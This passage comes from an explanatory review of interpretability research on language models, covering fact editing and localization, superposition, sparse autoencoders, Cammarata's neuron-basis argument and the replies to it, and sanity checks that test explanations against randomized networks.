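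The key $k_*$ is the average of the neuron activations at the last token of "Angela Merkel" when the name follows various short random texts. To find the value $v_*$, ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "French", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Angela Merkel is a". It then changes the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

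Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$. For a different name with key $k$, the output changes only in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if the keys have little in common. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activations tend to occur together and helps keep the edit from changing other stored facts.

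In tests on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the editing method ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was the more probable one 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary retraining of a layer on the new fact did as well on the original wording but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when the prompt starts from Seattle and asks for the landmark, so what the model stores isn't like a database entry that can be looked up from either end.

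Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and trying to edit each one at several layers. If editing works by changing the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact, but it did not. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

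Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, so failure at that layer probably accounts for much of the variation that the choice of layer explains. This makes the result less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one is still little evidence of where the fact was stored. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the model to give the right answer when the name was noisy. Even in the last task, which they had designed to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation. They tentatively suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer might override information that the model adds at others. They still think causal tracing shows where vectors carry information about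 a fact, but they argue that this is a different question from where to intervene to change it.

Later work suggests that the locations are even less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between how much a layer mattered for recall and how well editing it worked was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other. These figures compare layers, not individual facts, so the high one doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. The difference between them does suggest that the mismatch between recall and editing is worse in some models than in others.

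### Looking for the fact in individual neurons

The three-stage account shows roughly where recall happens, but not how a feed-forward sublayer turns a name into an attribute. Nanda and colleagues tried to find out how Pythia does this for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They narrowed the lookup down to the five feed-forward sublayers in layers 2 to 6, which have about 10,000 neurons each. After layer 6, a simple linear calculation on the surname's vector reveals the sport.

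The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons respond to a full name, such as "Michael Jordan", and write "basketball" into the residual stream. But the neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving a signal specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done some of the work of combining the first and last names. Another hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers then look up. If those first layers only scrambled the names, their output would reveal nothing about the sport, but the sport became steadily easier to read throughout them. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the scrambling hypothesis is partly true, but they couldn't find a version of it they could test. They stopped after about six or seven months of full-time work in total.

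Nanda and colleagues think the nature of the task may explain why they failed to reverse-engineer this kind of recall. Modular addition follows a rule, but no rule connects Tim Duncan with basketball or George Brett with baseball, so the model has to memorise each pair. Training doesn't push the model to arrange these memories in a way that people find tidy, but it does push the model to compress them by letting many facts share the same neurons. The researchers therefore recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table, and studying what the table produces and how later layers use it. They regard their failure as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer an entire model, but not as proof that this kind of recall can't be explained. They also studied only 1,500 facts across about 50,000 neurons, so many explanations could fit the data equally well.

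### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, June 2026) studies whole layers instead of neurons, to find which ones have to process the name before the model can give the right answer. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the study used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. The Merkel prompt is the paper's running example.

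The first step is to find the layer at which the attribute becomes available, using an operation called locking. Locking copies the vectors at the name's positions after some layer into all later layers, so that the name is not processed further while the rest of the prompt is processed as normal. The attribute is available from the earliest layer at which the name can be locked and the model still answers "German". On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

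A second operation, isolating, shows which of the layers up to that point were necessary. The researchers pass Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers, feeding the output of each directly into the next. In the layers they skip, the name's positions hold activations from the Bill Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. At each step, the search makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In their worked example, the attribute is available at layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 produces "German", so the search goes to layer 4 first. From there it can jump to layer 8.

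The search ends with a route, which Hochman and colleagues define as a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer and from which no layer can be dropped. They then ran the search again without requiring the route to end by the layer that locking had identified. For most facts, they found a different route that also worked.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
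| Average layer at which the attribute is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main route, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative route | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative route ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Main routes whose final vector alone fails to produce the answer | 44.5% | 56.05% |

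For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could also join the start of the main route to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. So "German" doesn't seem to be stored in any one layer. Several layers have to process the name, and different sets of layers can do this. They think this may explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit could succeed by interfering with a step the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there.

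Loading the attributes and reading one out evidently overlap, which complicates the three-stage account. If the model finished loading before it read an attribute out, later layers should need only the name's vector at the end of the route. To test this, Hochman and colleagues put that vector into every later layer and filled all the earlier ones with activations from the Gates prompt. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.05%, so the vector often wasn't enough. It was necessary, however, since replacing it and everything after it with Gates activations ruined more than 99% of the answers. In about half of Llama's main routes and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information about the name on to later positions. In roughly 15% of all routes, this happened in the first layer, before the researchers expected the attribute to exist.

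Both models are small by current standards, and one-token answers to short factual prompts are about the simplest form of recall. The greedy search can miss routes, so the actual redundancy may be higher. It's also unclear whether the models use the alternative routes in normal runs. Hochman and colleagues say these routes could be leftovers from training that work only when researchers force the computation through them. The position of the alternative routes also depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with earlier Merkel vectors instead of Gates activations, the main routes hardly changed, but Llama's alternative routes ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

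### At the end of the prompt

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) studied the last position, where the answer has to arrive. Rana gave four models 2,256 questions with recurring answers, such as "Argentina", and averaged the last-position vectors of the questions that a model answered the same way. Rana then measured how often the vector for a new question lay closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Hochman and colleagues had found the attribute available at the name's position about ten layers earlier. Together, these results fit a read-out stage in the middle of the network.

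Rana also took questions that the models had answered wrongly and moved their vectors from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. This corrected 83% to 97% of the answers late in the network, depending on the model, but at most 1% before the jump. Rana suggests, but hasn't tested, that the earlier changes rarely work because the answer reaches the last position only later and overwrites them.

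A model's last-position vector also has to represent which fact the prompt requests. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate this from the fact itself, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. In Qwen2.5 3B, they compared the vectors for pairs of countries and removed the part of the difference that reflected the continents. At all 36 layers, the remainder correctly indicated which country the question was about. But removing or reversing it detectably affected the answers only from layer 28 onwards, when the vector already indicated the right continent for 96.9% of the questions. The representations of the request and the answer develop together in these layers, with no clear point at which one replaces the other.

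The effects were modest. Reversing the request at layer 32 changed the preferred answer on 15 of 96 questions, and deleting it changed none, although it made the model less sure. Wei and colleagues couldn't confirm that deleting the request weakened the representation of the continent in later layers. They also compared Qwen with small Llama and Gemma models on questions that named two countries. Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, while Llama had no sustained range of layers in which the request mattered. In all three models, the answer depended on the continent information through the late layers, and shifting that information from Africa towards Asia also shifted the answer from "African" towards "Asian". The shift rarely carried over when the model had to answer in made-up code words. All of these measurements cover only a few countries and one kind of fact, in models with 3 to 4 billion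 weights.

Researchers therefore have a good general account of the stages of recall, although more detailed experiments have made the boundaries between stages less clear. They can't fully explain how a model recalls any single fact. Nobody can list the weights that make Llama answer "German" for Merkel, or explain how those weights turn the name into the language. Researchers are trying to get closer with attribution graphs, which chart the steps behind one answer at a time. Even with a complete account of the stages, a user couldn't tell whether to believe an answer, because the vectors in Rana's experiment gathered around the model's answer whether it was true or false.

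## How much of a model's inner workings has been mapped?

Neurons are the obvious units for a map of a language model, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, such as Angela Merkel or names of languages, researchers could label them all and study how they interact. In 2020 a team led by Chris Olah, who now heads interpretability research at Anthropic, described some single-purpose neurons, such as ones that detect curves, in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. A neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023 likewise responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons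 polysemantic.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one recognisable property or concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts, including dog, apple and heart.

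For example, the two activations can be the coordinates of a point on a plane, with each concept given its own direction, 72° from the next. Dog is at 0°, apple at 72° and heart at 144°. The network measures how strongly each concept is present by how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only dog is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple (the cosine of 72°) and −0.81 for heart. A cutoff at 0.5 removes the false reading for apple. Both neurons are polysemantic because each helps represent several concepts, but the network can still distinguish the concepts.

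It fails when dog and heart are active together. Their sum points in apple's direction, giving a reading of 0.62 for apple and only 0.19 for each of the two concepts that are present. This matters little if concepts rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, a given pair appears together in one text in 10,000. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the interference between any two features can be small. In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed that tiny networks trained on rarely active features pack them in this way. This established that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron.

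### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers have to find the features' directions before they can label anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes a vector of activations $x$ from the language model, computes a much longer list of feature strengths $h$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

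ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, and *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on Stanford's website, compares the full set to a dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

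The example with five concepts shows why the second term is needed. If every direction has length one, the autoencoder could rebuild the dog point from the dog direction at strength 1, or from the two directions on either side of it at strength 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty doesn't prevent collisions, though. When dog and heart occur together, the reconstruction with the smallest penalty is apple at strength 0.62, so the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the network.

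The autoencoder produces features without labels, so researchers or other language models read the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label. In Anthropic's 2023 model, which had one layer and 512 neurons, a rater scored how well such labels fitted, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A year later the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers set it to a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the old image network, where it split some of the mixed neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors that researchers had missed.

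### From Dallas to Austin

Explaining how a model produces an answer requires identifying its features and showing how they interact. In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced which others while the model processed one prompt.

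To draw one, they first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, it learns to reproduce what the feed-forward sublayers write into the residual stream, using features that are mostly inactive. For a given prompt they put these features in place of the sublayers, added back whatever error remained so that the output was exactly the original one, and kept the attention shares fixed at their original values. This makes the influence of one feature on a later one simple to calculate. It is the activation of the source feature multiplied by a fixed weight for the connection:

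$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The researchers then removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step inference with a memorised association. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

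The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even a successful graph leaves things out. Because the method fixes the attention shares, it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". The error terms are also unexplained by definition. Without them, the model built from transcoder features produced the same next token as Claude on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

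### Why enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fell

In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples, and compared them with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. This was disappointing because features were supposed to be the concepts that the model itself uses, so people had hoped they would generalise better.

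AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in January 2025, gave the same impression. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in text, and whether it can steer a model towards that concept. For detection, a very simple method was among the best. It takes the average of the model's activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. For steering, no method beat asking for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

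Some people also doubted whether the features were real. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that labels became less convincing on closer inspection. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

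Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they involve concepts that people had already named and collected examples of. Autoencoders are more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and DeepMind's team kept them as a tool partly for that reason. But it is hard to claim that a dictionary maps a model's concepts if a second run produces a mostly different dictionary.

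### The argument that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata worked on the 2020 study of InceptionV1. He thinks the field was wrong to give up on neurons, and that it did so partly because of evidence he had helped produce.

He starts with the cat-and-car neuron, number 4e:55. After seeing its images hundreds of times, he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, and settled on a V shape, as in the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases make the reinterpretation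 persuasive. An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two objects, but "V shape" also fits pictures that nobody had used to argue for a mixture of cats and cars. A revision on 30 October made the more modest claim that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape links them.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced superposition to the field. In it, a car feature seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs, and the 2020 team assumed that later neurons would recombine it. He now finds that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last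 layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the small networks should have mixed cars with unrelated things.

His explanation for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to new things, each close to what it already responded to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responded to unrelated things. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another case in *I Can See Everything*, in which a neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses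 and to some Bengali. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali turned out to be "pr" words too.

Other researchers' work gives some support to parts of Cammarata's view. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons probably wasn't using superposition. The network was exploiting a flaw in the training labels, and its advantage vanished when the researchers removed the flaw. Because this is a single toy network, it provides only limited evidence about superposition in general. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that odd combinations of meanings recur in models with different architectures and training. So, as Cammarata would expect, the combinations aren't random. But Gong and colleagues still attribute them to superposition and don't find them fully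 intelligible.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he has since re-examined that model with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

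A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's negative activations stay close to zero, so only its positive activations can be large. In Qwen and Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two ends may respond to different things. If a neuron's positive end responded to rivers and its negative end to tax law, an audit of neurons would count one neuron that responds to two unrelated topics, while an audit of poles would count two poles that each respond to one topic.

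The two GPT-2 XL figures avoid that problem but measure different things. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The 1.7% are the neurons whose predictions scored at least 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variation in activity. The 70% are neurons that seem to have one main meaning. A neuron can meet the second standard and fail the first, for example if "ships" is a fair summary of what it does but a poor guide to how strongly it responds to each word about ships. With a sample of 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so the choice of standard matters much more. Mowshowitz likewise warns that interpretability didn't jump from 1.7% to 90% on any like-for-like comparison.

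Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says in a footnote that the share of neurons with a single function depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. His *Titanic* neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He removed the overall score from a draft, then added a rough number back because early readers felt lost without one.

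### The replies

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about what neurons do together. In a joking example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with one for socks. Labeling each neuron correctly wouldn't reveal what the two do in combination.

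Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped create AxBench and so has no particular attachment to sparse autoencoders, said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute). At the time, Goodfire had released no technical paper that would let others check the audit. The company also has a financial interest in the answer, since it was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 on the prospect of making models interpretable.

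Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, gave the lowest estimate. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Press accounts differ on whether he or Nanda said that a full explanation has to cover circuits, meaning how neurons connect and work together. On that view, the 0.01% and 90% figures don't contradict each other, just as someone could know the job of nearly every employee in a large company and still have little idea how it came to a particular decision. Hilton's figure is a rough judgement, because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model they understand.

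Cammarata accepts some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that people had taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Tests of the neuron view

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which descriptions fit best. An AI agent then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second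 model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

These tests are much better evidence than the essay's audit, because a wrong description would usually fail them. The 95% is the less impressive figure, since random text is easy to reject. The description "football" would do quite well for a neuron that detects only one particular kind of football injury. Simulating activity token by token is harder. Tigges and colleagues also claim less than the essay's title suggests. They find that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, and acknowledge that some are polysemantic.

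Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B involved in answers about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output promotes "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes Nanda's objection harder to settle, since whether the John neuron has one job or two depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output.

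In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them to detect it, with no further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than trained classifiers at DeepMind, so returning to neurons hasn't removed that weakness. Neurons are easier to obtain, though, because researchers don't need to train a second network to find them.

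In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. Including it raised the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. The group hasn't yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

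### Three ways to count

How much of a single model has been mapped depends on how it is measured, and counting labelled parts gives the highest figure. If 90% of the poles active in the largest Gemma model had good labels, a complete account of one token would still involve more than 250,000 labelled items and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. Counting labels also doesn't show how much is missing. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

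Researchers who use sparse autoencoders more often report the share of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction with simply guessing the average activation $\bar x$ every time:

$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0.9 can overstate how much of a model has been mapped, because the formula weighs activations by their size, and a small part of a vector can decide the answer. In 2024, OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features, and its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah has suggested that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may be part of this dark matter.

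Predicting behaviour is the most demanding measure and the closest to what a user needs. So far researchers have mostly managed it for one neuron or one prompt at a time. Transluce, the lab that traced the 9.11 mistake, has built circuits directly from neurons. On questions like the one about Dallas, it could change the answer by steering the few neurons that represented the state. This kind of prediction is useful, but somebody had to choose the question first. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability researchers originally hoped to both explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description based on the texts that activated a neuron in the past may not hold for a prompt unlike any of them, and nobody has yet shown that a map of a large model can be used to reliably predict its answers to such prompts.

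## How can an explanation of a model's internals be shown to be right?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without allowing for false alarms. If someone tests 1,000 places, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond even when none does.

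*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. The researchers took BERT, an early language model from Google, replaced its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, even though the randomized network had learned nothing.

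Correcting for the number of comparisons gets rid of the correlations, but the probe's success probably has another cause. Reviews contain words like "awful", and even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so the probe can learn from the words. The fair comparison is therefore with random networks instead of with guessing. If a researcher trains probes on $B$ random networks, and $k$ of them do at least as well as the probe on the trained network, the p-value is

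$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, $k=3$ gives 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and $k=6$ gives 0.07. The researchers ran this test on 1,000 sentences. At every layer of the trained BERT, the sentiment probe did far better than guessing but failed the test against the random copies. A probe for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in later layers. But a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the network learned the property being probed.

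### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features for researchers to label. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with a copy from before training and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, except that one of the two kept its trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

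A Llama model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To test a label, the researchers highlighted words in passages and had Llama judge, from the label alone, which passages had the right words highlighted. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower.

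One feature in a random copy helps explain this. Its label described it as responding to adjectives of size, but in all three examples given, only the word "small" activated it. The label is fairly accurate, but the network only had to keep "small" distinct from other words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which didn't happen in the random ones. So the autoencoders did find something different in trained models, which the label scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming autoencoders learn nothing real. They also mention two earlier studies, one of a one-layer language model and one of chess models, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

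In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoders and left the language models unchanged. In some versions, the feature directions were random and fixed. In others, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. In a third kind, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random.

| Score | Autoencoders with random parts | Fully trained autoencoders |
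|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The versions with limited movement weren't completely random, because each direction could still turn by up to 37°, which leaves room to learn. Even so, the last row shows that an autoencoder with largely random parts can do well on a standard editing test, so success on an intervention test like this doesn't settle whether an explanation is right.

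Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. But three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### From a plausible label to a prediction

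Researchers hold explanations to several standards, which roughly get harder to meet. Suppose that someone has found a feature and labelled it "Germany".

| Standard | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| The label looks right | The passages that activate the feature most are about Germany |
| The label predicts activations | Someone who has only the label can tell which new passages will activate the feature |
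| An intervention works as predicted | Strengthening or removing the feature changes answers about Germany and leaves other answers alone |
| The explanation predicts behaviour | Researchers can use it to forecast what the model will do with kinds of text they haven't studied |

The feature for "small" shows how little the first two standards can establish. Labels can also meet the second standard fairly well and fail the third. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied stricter tests than predicting activations to the labels GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL's neurons. It tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its label and on no others, and whether it had a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons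 had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

An intervention can also work as predicted when the explanation behind it is wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender, and writes "El doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model write "el". The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or for "male", in which case it may not be. On text like the training data, both labels predict the same activations and the same effects of switching the neuron off. Only a different kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor, would show which label is right. The paper also cites a real feature for refusing requests, which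 researchers had identified in chat conversations and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to meet the hardest of these standards. They trained 270 tiny transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could get every answer right in the training data by checking either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested. The models all classified ordinary strings almost perfectly but disagreed about strings like this one.

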